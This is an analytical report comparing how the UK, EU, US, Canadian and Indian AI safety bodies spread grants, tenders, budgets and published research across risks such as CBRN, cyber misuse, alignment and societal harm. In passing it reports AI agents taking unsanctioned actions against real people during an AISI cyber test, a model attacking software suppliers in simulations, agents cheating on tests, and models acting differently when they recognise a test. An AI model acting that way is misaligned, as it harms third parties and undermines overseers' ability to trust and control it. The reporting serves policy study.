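The website gives no reason. The simplest explanation is that the money had run out, which fits AISI's later statement that the first round used the whole £27 million. AISI may have promised another round hoping to find new donors. The break-up of DSIT in July is another possible reason, because applications went through DSIT's funding website. The flat budget is a less convincing explanation, because AISI already knew about it when it promised the round.

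AISI announced follow-up funding for both the Alignment Project and the Systemic Safety Grants, but does not appear to have delivered either on the original terms. The missing second phase of the systemic grants is therefore weaker evidence of a bias against societal research than it would be if the alignment funding had gone ahead as planned. The comparison is not exact, because the first round of alignment grants was nearly seven times as large.

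AISI has not named a replacement for the second round. The £120 million from the October Budget could pay for one, since the Treasury included research among the money's purposes, but it did not promise any of the money to outside researchers. A new programme of "academic grants" could cover any of the five risks, so the next call may not be for alignment research.

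## Published research, counted by risk category

The grant lists show what AISI pays outsiders to study, but the best public record of its own researchers' work is what they publish. AISI published at least 53 research posts on its blog from 6 May 2025 to 26 October 2026. Of these, 14 were about alignment, nine about cyber misuse, seven about societal resilience and two about CBRN. The other 21 related to several risks or to none of them. The CBRN count is almost certainly a poor guide to how much work AISI does on the subject, because five of the 25 charts in its main public report are about chemistry and biology.

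### The count

The AI Security Institute (AISI) blog has 71 posts from the day AISI published its research agenda to 26 October 2026, though one or two from after April 2026 may be missing from that total. AISI labels 18 of them "Organisation", which it uses mostly for partnerships, funding news and progress reports. The other 53 are the research posts. The count excludes papers by grant holders.

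The table classifies each post by the harm its title and summary put first. AISI's own labels would give somewhat different counts. For example, AISI files its post on AI-enabled crime under Societal Resilience, while the common rules place fraud and similar crimes under "general or other".

| Category | Posts | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | 2 | Filtering the training data of protein models; whether coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools |
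| Cyber misuse | 9 | Tests of three named models; pace of progress; open against closed models; multi-step attacks; computing budgets for tests; help for defenders; testing software |
| Alignment | 14 | Control and oversight (5); other misaligned or unsanctioned behaviour (9) |
| Societal resilience | 7 | Persuasion; chatbots and voters; whether AI admits to being AI; flattery of users; tools for AI agents; productivity at work; the team's research plan |
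| Systemic risk (UK sense) | 0 | – |
| General or other | 21 | Testing tools and methods (10); safeguards and model security (6); crime (2); security of AISI's own systems (2); limits of current AI (1) |

Both CBRN posts appeared on 26 October 2026, and the category was empty before then. The most closely related earlier post, from late 2024, was about how to evaluate AI as a scientific assistant.

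Cyber misuse grew fastest, from one of the 21 research posts in the 2025 part of the period to eight of the 32 in 2026. Societal resilience went from three posts to four, about one every two and a half months in both years, and its share slipped from 14% to 13%. The blog therefore shows no sign that societal resilience was crowded out in absolute terms between the two years, and only a slight sign that it was in relative terms.

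None of the 14 research posts after 8 June 2026 was about societal research. Only two were about cyber misuse, so cyber posts did not simply replace societal ones. Part of AISI's attention that autumn went to an accident of its own, in which AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test. AISI published an incident report, and later an investigation of why the model had behaved that way. Blog posts also lag behind research, so a gap of under five months may mean very little.

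### What changes with the rules

The next table recounts the posts under four other rules.

| Category | One category per post | Doubtful posts split in half | Testing tools separate | Testing tools spread | "Organisation" posts added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5.3 | 2 |
| Cyber misuse | 9 | 10.5 | 7 | 12.3 | 9 |
| Alignment | 14 | 12.5 | 13 | 17.3 | 17 |
| Societal resilience | 7 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
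| Systemic risk (UK sense) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| General or other | 21 | 22 | 11 | 11 | 36 |
| Testing tools and methods | – | – | 13 | – | – |
| Total | 53 | 53 | 53 | 53 | 71 |

Fourteen posts could go in a second category. In one, AISI reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers in simulations. The post counts as alignment because nobody had told the model to attack, but it could also count as cyber misuse because the act was a cyber attack. Splitting such posts between their two categories brings cyber misuse within two posts of alignment. It also moves the equivalent of one post from societal resilience to systemic risk, because a study of the tools that AI agents use and the team's research plan both concern connected systems as well as single institutions.

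Three of the 13 posts on testing tools and methods focus on a single risk, such as the one on Inspect Cyber, software for running cyber tests. The main count puts each of those three under its risk and the other ten under "general or other". Moving all 13 into a single separate category would leave cyber misuse and societal resilience tied at seven posts each.

The "spread" column instead divides the ten general posts equally among CBRN, cyber misuse and alignment, the three fields AISI's post-training group concentrates on. This gives cyber misuse 12.3 posts and societal resilience seven. The equal division is a guess, but giving societal resilience a full share of the testing tools would probably be a worse guess, because most of the tools are for tests in which an AI agent carries out a long task.

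Adding the "Organisation" posts mainly enlarges the general category. Alignment gains three posts. Two are announcements about the Alignment Project, and the third, the investigation of AISI's incident, is research even though it is labelled "Organisation".

Excluding posts with no associated publication changes the result more than any of this, at least for the few months that can be compared. AISI keeps a separate page for its publications and related blog posts. From 17 February to 8 June 2026, the dates of 11 research posts match entries on that page.

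| Category | All 17 research posts, 17 February to 8 June 2026 | The 11 that match the publications page |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | 0 | 0 |
| Cyber misuse | 6 | 1 |
| Alignment | 5 | 4 |
| Societal resilience | 3 | 3 |
| General or other | 3 | 3 |

Cyber misuse drops from first place to last among the risks that have any posts. Matching by date is rough, and three other dates on the page match no dated post, so the true number of cyber publications may be two or three. The drop still makes sense, because several of the cyber posts are quick assessments of a newly released model, such as GPT-5.5 or Claude Mythos Preview, and AISI has reason to publish those within days. A count of blog posts therefore depends partly on when companies release models, and it exaggerates cyber misuse compared with a count of papers.

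### The Frontier AI Trends Report

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, summarises two years of tests. Counting its 25 charts by risk gives a rough measure of the space each risk gets.

| Category | Share of the 53 research posts | Charts in the report | Share of the 25 charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | 4% | 5 | 20% |
| Cyber misuse | 17% | 3 | 12% |
| Alignment | 26% | 2 | 8% |
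| Societal resilience | 13% | 6 | 24% |
| Systemic risk (UK sense) | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| General or other | 40% | 9 | 36% |

Societal resilience has the most charts of any single risk, which is some evidence against the view that AISI neglects it. However, two of the three charts on safeguards, counted here as general, involve attempts to get a model to give forbidden answers about biology. Counting both under CBRN would give it seven charts, more than societal resilience. The general section on agents also includes a chart on the length of cyber tasks, and counting it under cyber misuse would bring that category to four.

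For CBRN, the two measures differ too much for both to reflect the amount of work. AISI worked on chemistry and biology throughout May to December 2025 but published no research posts on either, and then produced five charts on them. The charts draw on two private sets of more than 280 questions each, protocols that outside readers have not seen, and laboratory experiments.

The report covers only the societal effects that AISI considers closely tied to progress in AI capabilities, and leaves out "more diffuse economic or environmental effects". This resembles the streetlight effect, in which researchers study what is easiest to observe. However, AISI explains the choice by its position between technical testing and real-world risk, and other parts of government study the economy.

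### Four studies

Most of the numbers below come from the Trends Report, and they show what AISI counts as a result in each field.

For CBRN, AISI asked people without a scientific background to write a laboratory protocol (step-by-step instructions) for recovering a virus. One group could use leading AI models, and the other could use only the internet. AISI scores protocols on a ten-point scale. A score below five means an essential component is missing and the procedure cannot work. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times higher for the group with AI, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9.

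A ratio of odds is easy to misread as a ratio of success rates. AISI gives the ratio without the underlying rates, so the practical size of the effect is unclear. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean 54% in the AI group, but if only 2% had, it would mean 9%. AISI checked selected protocols in a laboratory, but people who can write workable instructions may still be unable to carry them out, let alone make a weapon.

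The cyber tests have tasks at four levels of difficulty, from tasks a technically minded beginner could do to tasks that need at least ten years' experience. AISI normally runs each task ten times and averages the success rates. In late 2023, the best models succeeded in fewer than 9% of attempts at apprentice-level tasks. By late 2025, they succeeded in 50%, and one model had become the first to complete an expert-level task.

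The score also depends on how much effort the testers make. AISI spent two weeks improving the instructions and tools it gave to one model, and the model's success rate rose by nearly ten percentage points. Results also go out of date quickly. The Trends Report describes models struggling with attacks that require many consecutive steps, but by May 2026, according to the AI Security Institute blog, GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish.

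In its research on human influence, AISI surveyed nearly 2,500 British voters about the 2024 general election. Among those who used chatbots, 32% had asked one about election topics in the week before the vote, which AISI estimates is 13% of eligible voters. It then ran randomised trials in which some people researched political issues with a chatbot and others searched the internet. Belief in true claims rose and belief in false claims fell by almost exactly the same amount in both groups.

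This result is reassuring, but perhaps only for chatbots that are not meant to persuade anyone. In separate experiments, AISI measured people's views before and after conversations with various models. Training models for persuasion made them more persuasive but also made their claims less accurate. AISI also acknowledges other research showing that AI does increase belief in misinformation.

The societal resilience study examined what AI agents can do in finance. Agents connect to outside services through small programs called MCP servers, which developers list in public directories. AISI collected 27,899 listings and picked out more than 1,000 related to finance. A language model, with human checks, sorted these into five levels of autonomy, the highest of which covers servers that can carry out actions such as transferring assets. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of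 new servers fell into the top levels, with the sharpest rise in the final month.

AISI did not verify that the programs worked as advertised, and a listing does not show that anyone used the program to move money. The study counts as societal resilience research because AISI wanted to know whether agents are reliable enough for critical sectors.

All four studies measure a stand-in for the feared harm: a written protocol, a solved exercise, a belief after one conversation, or a listed program. The stand-ins in the societal studies are not obviously further from the harm than the one in the biological study. A numerical score also does not guarantee that a test measures what it is meant to. The AI Security Institute took part in a review of 445 language model tests, which found that popular ones often fail to do this reliably. If cyber and CBRN research does attract more money because it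 is measurable, funders may be drawn partly by the appearance of precision.

### What a publication count misses

The most important omission from these counts is secret work. The AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in its research agenda that it could not publish the "full scope of our methods and research objectives" because the work is sensitive. AISI withheld its methods for the most dangerous tests even in the Trends Report.

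This understates work on CBRN and cyber misuse the most, but in different ways. Whole biology projects can go unpublished, and AISI's publications page, which ran to June 2026, has no label for chemistry or biology. In cyber, AISI often publishes the score but withholds the details of the tasks. A count of posts will include that work, but judging effort by the length or depth of what AISI publishes would underrate it. Persuasion research involves less sensitive detail, and academic researchers want to publish it in journals, as with AISI's persuasion study, which appeared in *Science*.

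The number of papers is also a poor measure of spending. The MCP study used public directories and a language model to sort them, while the protocol study needed volunteers, expert markers and a laboratory, yet each might produce one publication. AISI did three of the nine cyber posts jointly, with US CAISI, the National Cyber Security Centre and the company Irregular. It also worked with another government unit on its productivity study, which counts under societal resilience. Counting each joint post as half would lower cyber misuse from nine to 7.5 and societal resilience from seven to 6.5.

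### Counts of the wider field

AISI's output looks less unusual beside that of companies and universities. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, each with an author at one of five AI companies or six American universities. They used OpenAI's o3-mini model to help identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, then sorted those into eight groups by title and abstract. They split credit for each paper among institutions by their share of its authors, so a company with two of four authors got credit for half a paper.

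The companies increasingly studied alignment and testing before release, and gave less attention to problems after release, such as biased output. Based on keyword searches, only 4% of the corporate papers and 6% of the academic ones dealt with what the researchers considered high-stakes areas of use, including persuasion, misinformation, medicine, finance and copyright. Government institutes were not in the sample.

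AISI's figure of 13% for societal resilience covers a wider category than the 4% and 6% figures. Only three or four of its 53 research posts, or 6% to 8%, would clearly match the topics on that list (persuasion, voters' beliefs, and perhaps flattery and an AI's honesty about its identity). That is close to the universities' share. Alignment and testing methods together make up about half of AISI's research posts, so the overall pattern is similar to the companies'.

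Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, since a company has little reason to publicise harm done by its own products. That cannot explain much at AISI, because AISI has no products to sell. Their other explanation fits AISI better, which is that research on AI in use needs records of real conversations, failures and complaints, and companies hold nearly all of them. An institute that can get early access to a model, but not to the logs of its later use, can run laboratory tests much more easily. AISI's societal studies support this to a degree. It paid for surveys, counted public listings, and studied emotional dependence on chatbots partly by watching an online forum during a service failure, when posting rose to more than 30 times its usual rate.

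This is still a kind of streetlight effect, but the remedy would be different. A budget reserved for societal research might correct the tilt if managers prefer measurable risks, but if researchers lack the data, a right to see them would help more than extra money. Strauss and colleagues recommend wider access for outside researchers. That is unsurprising from a team at the AI Disclosures Project, but the argument is sound regardless of their affiliation.

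In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh reviewed mainly peer-reviewed research and found work on a wide range of risks at every stage of an AI system's life. They concluded that the literature does not support the common association of AI safety with threats to human survival. They did not want to play down those threats, and they suggested that later reviews include more preprints, technical reports and online discussions.

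The two findings are compatible because a field can study many kinds of risk and still put most of its effort into a few. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined how many kinds of risk researchers study, while Strauss and colleagues examined how much research each kind gets. Their sources also differ, since peer-reviewed literature excludes much of what companies publish on their own websites, which Strauss and colleagues collected for Anthropic and OpenAI. A review limited to peer-reviewed papers would also miss most of AISI's cyber research from spring 2026, which appeared as blog posts.

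## Budgets and contracts in the European Union and the United States

AISI has never published what it spends on testing for each risk. The European Commission came close in 2025, when it offered contractors about €9 million to help its AI Office assess leading models, with a separate contract for each kind of risk. About 62% of the money was for CBRN, cyber attack and loss of control, and about 26% was for harms to society. Like AISI, the American centre has a single budget figure, and its stated priorities concern competition with China as much as the dangers of AI.

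### The AI Office tender

The tender was worth €9,080,000, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025), from the trade publication MLex, reported the tender's opening on 2 May 2025. Companies had until 25 August to bid, and the money came from the Digital Europe Programme, the EU's fund for digital technology, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*.

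The AI Office wanted the help because it enforces the AI Act. The European Commission's tender notice, also titled *Artificial Intelligence Act*, cites three of the law's articles. Article 89 lets the office monitor whether companies comply, and Article 92 lets it evaluate their models. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a company to reduce a risk or restrict a model's availability. Unlike AISI, the Commission could therefore use a bad test result to justify an order.

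Five of the six lots each cover one risk and involve similar tasks. The contractor first holds workshops with the AI Office to work out how the harm might happen and where to set a threshold. For CBRN, one scenario might be a biology graduate who asks a model how to grow a dangerous virus, with the threshold set at some increase in the graduate's chance of success. The contractor then builds tests that only the Commission can see, presumably so that companies can't train their models to pass them, and fits existing public tests into the same framework. It also writes a standard procedure and report form and briefs the Commission on new models and incidents. On request, it carries out larger studies, such as comparing what people can do with and without a model's help.

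The sixth lot covers software, cloud support and methods for testing AI agents on any of the risks, so it counts as "general or other".

The prices of the five risk lots come from an Effective Altruism Forum post, *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, which encouraged safety researchers to apply for European money. They add up to €8 million, which leaves €1.08 million of the €9.08 million total for the sixth lot. That is plausible, but the official tender documents would be a better source. The prices date from the tender stage, so the winning bids may have been lower.

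FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, leads the group that won the CBRN lot, according to its announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). Its partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which models the risks of AI. FAR.AI will also attack models' safeguards as a subcontractor on the manipulation lot. The consultancy Technopolis Group is working on the sociotechnical lot, according to its announcement, *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (2026), but it may not be leading it. The other winners should be in the award notices that the EU publishes for contracts of this size.

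| Lot | Category | Price at tender | Share of all six lots | Share of the five risk lots | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. CBRN | CBRN | €1.8m | 20% | 22.5% | FAR.AI, SecureBio and SaferAI |
| 2. Cyber offence | Cyber misuse | €2.0m | 22% | 25% | Not confirmed |
| 3. Loss of control | Alignment | €1.8m | 20% | 22.5% | Not confirmed |
| 4. Harmful manipulation | Societal resilience | €1.2m | 13% | 15% | Leader not confirmed; FAR.AI is a subcontractor |
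| 5. Sociotechnical risks | Societal resilience or systemic risk (UK sense) | €1.2m | 13% | 15% | Leader not confirmed; Technopolis takes part |
| 6. Testing of AI agents | General or other | About €1.08m | 12% | – | Not confirmed |

All of this money is for systemic risk in the EU sense, which includes CBRN and cyber attack, but at most 13% of it is for systemic risk in the UK sense. The fifth lot covers the disruption of society and the erosion of democratic processes, according to BABL AI. It could therefore belong in either of two categories, but the two societal lots total €2.4 million either way.

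FAR.AI's contract lasts three years, so the CBRN lot is worth only about €600,000 a year. If the other lots last as long, the whole tender comes to about €3 million a year, or a little over 4% of AISI's £60 million. DSIT once considered a similar but larger agreement, worth an estimated £19.5 million, for tests and human studies in chemistry, biology, cyber and other fields. It did not plan to divide the agreement into lots, so its notice gives no price for any one risk.

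### Does the money follow the code of practice?

The prices can also be compared with an official EU list of risks, in the code of practice for general-purpose models that the Commission published in July 2025. Companies can follow the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. It lists four risks that every maker of the most capable models must assess: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The first four lots cover the same risks. Sociotechnical risk is not one of the four, though companies following the code must also look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights and society.

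The Commission opened the tender about two months before it published the final code, but the drafters had settled on the same four risks by their third draft, in March 2025. The officials who planned the tender most likely knew that draft and added a fifth lot to cover what it left out.

The amounts match the type of harm much more closely than they match whether a risk is on the list. The three risks that could kill many people or bring down critical systems got between €1.8 million and €2 million each. The two societal risks, harmful manipulation and sociotechnical risk, got €1.2 million each, a quarter less than the €1.6 million each risk would have received from an equal split of the €8 million. The four listed risks averaged €1.7 million, more than the unlisted sociotechnical risk, but harmful manipulation got no more than sociotechnical risk despite being on the list.

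The streetlight effect does not explain this split well. Loss of control is probably the hardest of the five risks to measure, because nobody has seen a full case of it and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, yet it got as much money as CBRN. Manipulation got a third less than loss of control, although AISI's experiments showed that persuasion is fairly easy to measure. The officials may have thought the first three risks more serious, and may also have expected the work on them to cost more, since a biological study can need a laboratory. The Commission says the scope of the tasks varies by lot, which would also affect the price.

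The Commission set all five prices at once and from one budget, so they show relative priorities more clearly than anything AISI has published, but one purchase is too little evidence to settle the matter. Because the prices were set at the same time, they also don't show change over time. No earlier tender exists in which societal risks had a larger share, so nobody can say that these risks lost money to cyber attack.

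The sixth lot widens the gap slightly. Tests of agents mostly involve long computer tasks, which matter more for cyber attack and loss of control than for manipulation. Dividing its €1.08 million equally between those two risks would raise cyber misuse to 28% of the total and alignment to 26%. The societal lots would stay at 26% combined, compared with 74% for the other three risks.

### Staff at the AI Office

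The contracts don't cover the AI Office's own staff, who probably cost far more than €3 million a year. There seems to be no public count of them by unit or by risk. In July 2026 the European Commission (2026) advertised for four kinds of specialist, particularly for supervision and enforcement. One was a technology specialist, who would join the scientific and technical teams that enforce the Act. The advertisement doesn't show whether that person will work on pathogens or on chatbots, so it is less useful for working out how staff are divided among risks than AISI's advertisements, which name the team.

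The contract shares in the table may reflect gaps in the office's expertise as much as its priorities. An office with ten of its own staff working on manipulation and none on biology, for example, would have good reason to buy more help with biology. The Systemic Safety Grants similarly covered subjects that AISI's own teams did not.

### US CAISI's budget

US CAISI is funded from NIST's AI budget. For fiscal year 2026, which ended in September 2026, Congress gave NIST $55 million for AI, including up to $10 million for US CAISI. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which House members ask for more funding, gives both figures but describes the $10 million as set aside. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill* quotes Congress's wording as "up to $10,000,000".

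Other documents give different figures. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists an AI budget of $56 million for 2026 and existing funding of $11 million for the centre. Both are $1 million above Congress's figures, so the same $1 million may account for both differences. The think tank IFP puts the centre's operating budget at $15 million. That matches Transformer's figure, which includes part of a loan.

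For 2027, the administration asked for $27 million for the centre, $16 million more than the $11 million it already has. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation by two NIST officials, gives the total as $28 million. That figure seems to include the whole $17 million increase proposed for NIST's AI budget, although nearly $1 million of the increase is an inflation adjustment for all of NIST's AI work.

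| Fiscal year | NIST's AI budget | US CAISI's part | Staff on all of NIST's AI work (full-time equivalent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $51m | Not given | 67 |
| 2026 | $55m–56m | $10m–11m | 82 |
| 2027 (requested) | $73m | $27m | 111 |

NIST does not give the centre's own headcount. The staff figures in the table cover everyone at the agency who works on AI, including staff of the Information Technology Laboratory, which has its own AI programme. If all the centre's staff come under this budget line, it must have fewer than 82 people. Transformer's estimate is far lower, at less than a third of AISI's staff.

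In 2025 NIST committed $38.2 million of its $51 million appropriation for AI, about three-quarters. It planned to commit $70 million in 2026, presumably including what was left over from 2025. There is no separate figure for how much the centre committed. If the centre also underspent, the $10 million is a poor measure of what went into testing.

Under the request, funding for the rest of NIST's AI work would stay at about $46 million, while the centre's share of the AI budget would rise from 20% to 37%. The administration also wants to cut NIST's biotechnology funding from $57 million to $38 million and its quantum science funding from $90 million to $62 million. Those are cuts to laboratory science in general, and they don't show which AI risks would get more or less money.

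Congress had not passed the 2027 budget by mid-November 2026. The government was funded by a stopgap law that expires on 11 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). Under such laws, agencies usually keep spending at the previous year's rate, which is consistent with the $10 million a year that the Associated Press reported in November.

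House Republicans are discussing a much larger sum for the centre. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, said that it probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. In June a House committee advanced his bill to establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). By late November House Republicans were hoping to pass an AI bill that would give the centre $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). They wanted to pass it before 3 January, when Democrats take control of the House. The bill would probably only authorise the money, so Congress would still have to provide it in a spending law each year.

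### What the American money is for

Of the requested $16 million increase, NIST assigns $11 million to rapid testing of American and foreign models to find out what they can do, where they are vulnerable and whether they threaten national security. (This is separate from the $11 million in the centre's existing budget, although the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) seems to treat them as the same money.) The other $5 million is for research and published evaluations, "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". Cyber and chemical or biological threats are the only kinds of misuse that NIST names in its case for the increase, and it does not divide the money between them.

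The jobs are slightly more informative. NIST wants 34 new posts, which it lists by title:

| Titles | Posts | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Senior cyber offense specialist | 2 | Cyber misuse |
| Physical scientist | 2 | CBRN, possibly |
| AI research scientist; research engineer or scientist; AI evaluations scientist | 14 | Unclear |
| Computer scientist; data scientist; IT specialist; other technical staff; AI standards architect | 11 | Unclear |
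| Managers and support staff | 5 | General or other |

Only the cyber posts clearly belong to one risk. A physical scientist, for example, might work on chemical weapons or something else. The list contains no biologist, although the centre can get that expertise in other ways. SecureBio (2026) says US CAISI gave it a contract for biological evaluations before the Commission chose it for the same kind of work. SecureBio does not give the price. The list also contains no social scientist, and NIST gives no sign of buying that expertise from outside.

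The centre also has very little for grants. In NIST's breakdown of the increase by type of spending, grants and similar payments account for $829,000, or about 5%, compared with $3 million for research contracts. British researchers who study AI in hospitals or courts could apply to AISI for funding, but American researchers in the same fields would have to apply to another agency.

In March 2026, NIST (2026) listed five areas of focus for the centre:

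- the spread and adoption of AI in the American economy;
- an international environment that favours American AI;
- competition between the United States and China;
- the secure use of American AI;
- the protection of American AI from adversaries.

The first three are about economic and strategic advantage, and the last two are about security. CBRN and alignment are not on the list by name, although the centre's web page mentions biosecurity and chemical weapons. Industrial competition, as well as catastrophic risk, may therefore take attention away from societal research in the United States. Time that scientists spend measuring how far a Chinese model lags behind American ones is also time not spent on catastrophic risks such as pandemics.

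### What the centre has published

The centre's published evaluations show a similar tendency. In September 2025 it compared models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, with American ones on performance, cost and security, and counted how often the models repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party. In 2026 it assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. Both evaluations count as "general or other" under the coding rule, because comparing a foreign model with American ones covers several risks. A post on how AI agents cheat in tests could count as general or as alignment. The centre also did cyber work with AISI. There are too few examples to calculate meaningful percentages, and they exclude any tests of American models that the centre did not publish.

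A full count would soon have been out of date anyway, because the centre stopped publishing its research in 2026. NIST had told Congress that the centre would publish eight evaluation reports in 2027 with the extra money and four without it. By 2029, those numbers would rise to 12 and five. If the centre does not start publishing again, it will miss even the lower target.

The silence came while the centre's leadership was changing. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months, according to the Associated Press story on ABC News. In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, relaying a report by The Information. Some critics told the Associated Press that politicians might alter or suppress the centre's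 findings. Others thought being closer to the president could bring it more money. Neither argument depends on which risks the centre studies.

### Fairness and misinformation

The American government has openly cut work on two kinds of social harm, discrimination and deepfakes. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had sent new terms to researchers working with its AI Safety Institute, as the centre was then called. The terms were part of the cooperative research agreement under which outside organisations join the institute's projects. The earlier version had asked for skills in "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness", and for work on models that discriminate by race, sex, age or wealth. NIST removed all three phrases, as well as tasks on labelling AI-made content and tracing where content came from, which are ways to counter deepfakes. It asked researchers instead to prioritise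 reducing "ideological bias".

NIST's current web page for the centre is consistent with this account because it mentions neither fairness nor responsible AI, but it doesn't show when the change happened or how much work stopped. The agreement covered voluntary cooperation and set no price, so it is impossible to say how much money or how many staff were withdrawn from the subject.

The second cut, which did involve money, began in April 2025, when the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of university research outside medicine, started cancelling grants that no longer matched its priorities. It named research on diversity and on misinformation among the subjects affected. It cancelled hundreds of grants that spring, and courts later made it restore some of them. Many of the cancelled projects had nothing to do with AI. A fair estimate of the loss to societal research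 on AI would require applying the coding rule to each cancelled grant and excluding those that the courts restored.

NSF said that research on combating misinformation could be used to infringe Americans' right to free speech, an argument President Trump had made in an executive order on his first day in office. NIST's new terms linked reducing "ideological bias" to human flourishing and economic competitiveness. Neither agency gave catastrophic risk as its reason, and nobody at either claimed that the money or researchers were needed for work on bioweapons.

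The government is also still interested in what AI systems tell people. The centre's duties include looking for malign foreign influence in other countries' models, and its DeepSeek study measured this. The centre has a stated duty to investigate a Chinese model that repeats a falsehood that suits Beijing, but not an American model that repeats a falsehood about an election. The $5 million for evaluations that promote "free speech and American values" could also pay for tests of political bias. These tests would use much the same methods as the fairness research that NIST dropped, such as asking a model the same question about different groups and comparing the answers.

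Social science as a whole may lose more. The president's 2027 budget would cut NSF by nearly 55% and eliminate its directorate for the social, behavioural and economic sciences, according to the *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026) by COSSA, an association that lobbies for social science. The House bill would cut NSF by 20% and leaves the directorate's future undecided. American researchers who want to study how AI changes workplaces might well apply to that directorate, so closing it would reduce societal research on AI even if the AI budget stayed the same.

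### The three governments compared

The money in AISI's three grant programmes is the closest British equivalent to the European prices. In the British column, the Challenge Fund is assumed to be split equally among its priorities, and the Alignment Project's total includes other funders' money.

| | UK: AISI's grants | EU: AI Office tender | US: CAISI's 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | £36m over several years | €9.08m, probably over three years | $27m for one year |
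| CBRN | 0% | 20% | Gap: named, but no price |
| Cyber misuse | 0% | 22% | Gap: named, but no price |
| Alignment | 83% | 20% | Gap: not named |
| Societal resilience and systemic risk (UK sense) | 12% | 26% | Gap: between 0% and 19% |
| General or other | 5% | 12% | Gap |
| The institute's own budget | £60m a year; gap: no split by risk | Gap: no figure found | $10m–11m in 2026; gap: no split by risk |
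| Staff | Over 100 technical staff; gap: no split by risk | Gap: no count by unit or risk | Gap: no separate headcount |

The 19% in the American column is the $5 million for published evaluations. The full 19% would count only if all the money went to evaluating what models say about public affairs, and most of it will probably go to ordinary capability tests.

The British and European percentages differ mainly because AISI and the AI Office were buying different things. AISI has its own teams for CBRN and cyber tests, while the AI Office pays contractors to do them. The European contracts would be better compared with AISI's internal spending on tests, but AISI does not divide that spending by risk. The EU's 26% for societal work therefore doesn't show that the Commission gives it twice the priority that the British government does. British grants for societal work total about £4.3 million,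 roughly twice the €2.4 million in the two European lots.

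## Budgets and grants in Canada, Asia and Australia

By March 2026, the Canadian AI Safety Institute's main research programme had announced 24 projects, none of them mainly about CBRN or AI-assisted cyber attacks. India's programme for safe and trusted AI has 13 projects, and none is mainly about either topic unless one on penetration testing counts as cyber. Both programmes include research on bias, which British ministers excluded from AISI's work in 2025.

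The counts by risk cover only these two countries. The comparison is incomplete because it leaves out Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia, which may publish equally full project lists.

### What Canada spends

The Canadian government launched its institute in November 2024 with C$50 million, according to *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence* (Brooks, 2025). More than half went to CIFAR, the research charity that also took part in the Alignment Project. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the department that runs the institute, records the contribution as C$27 million from November 2024 to March 2029, or about C$6 million a year. If the C$50 million covers the same period, the whole institute has about C$11 million a year, roughly a tenth of AISI's budget.

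CIFAR pays for research that academics propose. The Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*, a briefing for ministers, describes a second stream in which the National Research Council works on projects that meet government priorities. There seems to be no public list of those projects and no public headcount for the institute. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) credits the CIFAR programme with "55+ experts", who are probably mostly university researchers, not the institute's employees.

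In its June 2026 strategy, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada promised the institute another C$50 million to track emerging risks, do technical research and evaluate models. It did not give a period or divide the sum by risk. Karadeglija (2026) reported in *Solomon says need for global AI safety board is urgent* that the institute got C$2 million that December for research on cyber defence. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, announced the money days after an apparent attack on federal systems that affected at least 4,600 people and organisations. The C$2 million, which may be part of the June money, equals about half of the total that all 24 CIFAR projects received.

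Canada made its largest payment for AI safety outside the institute, to Yoshua Bengio's non-profit LawZero. In September 2026, LawZero secured C$300 million from the Canadian and German governments, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. Gowling WLG's *Investing In Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary of the federal budget, gives Canada's share as C$150 million, three times the institute's launch budget. LawZero is building an AI system to monitor other AI systems, so the money counts as alignment spending and puts most of Canada's spending on that risk outside the institute.

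### CIFAR's 24 projects

CIFAR made its awards in four rounds. The first was ten one-year grants of C$100,000 each (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). In the second, two larger teams got C$700,000 each over two years. The third was the four Canadian awards in the Alignment Project, at C$165,000 each. In March, eight more projects shared a little over C$1 million (Davidson, 2026, *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*).

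| Round | Lead | Subject | Category | Could also be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
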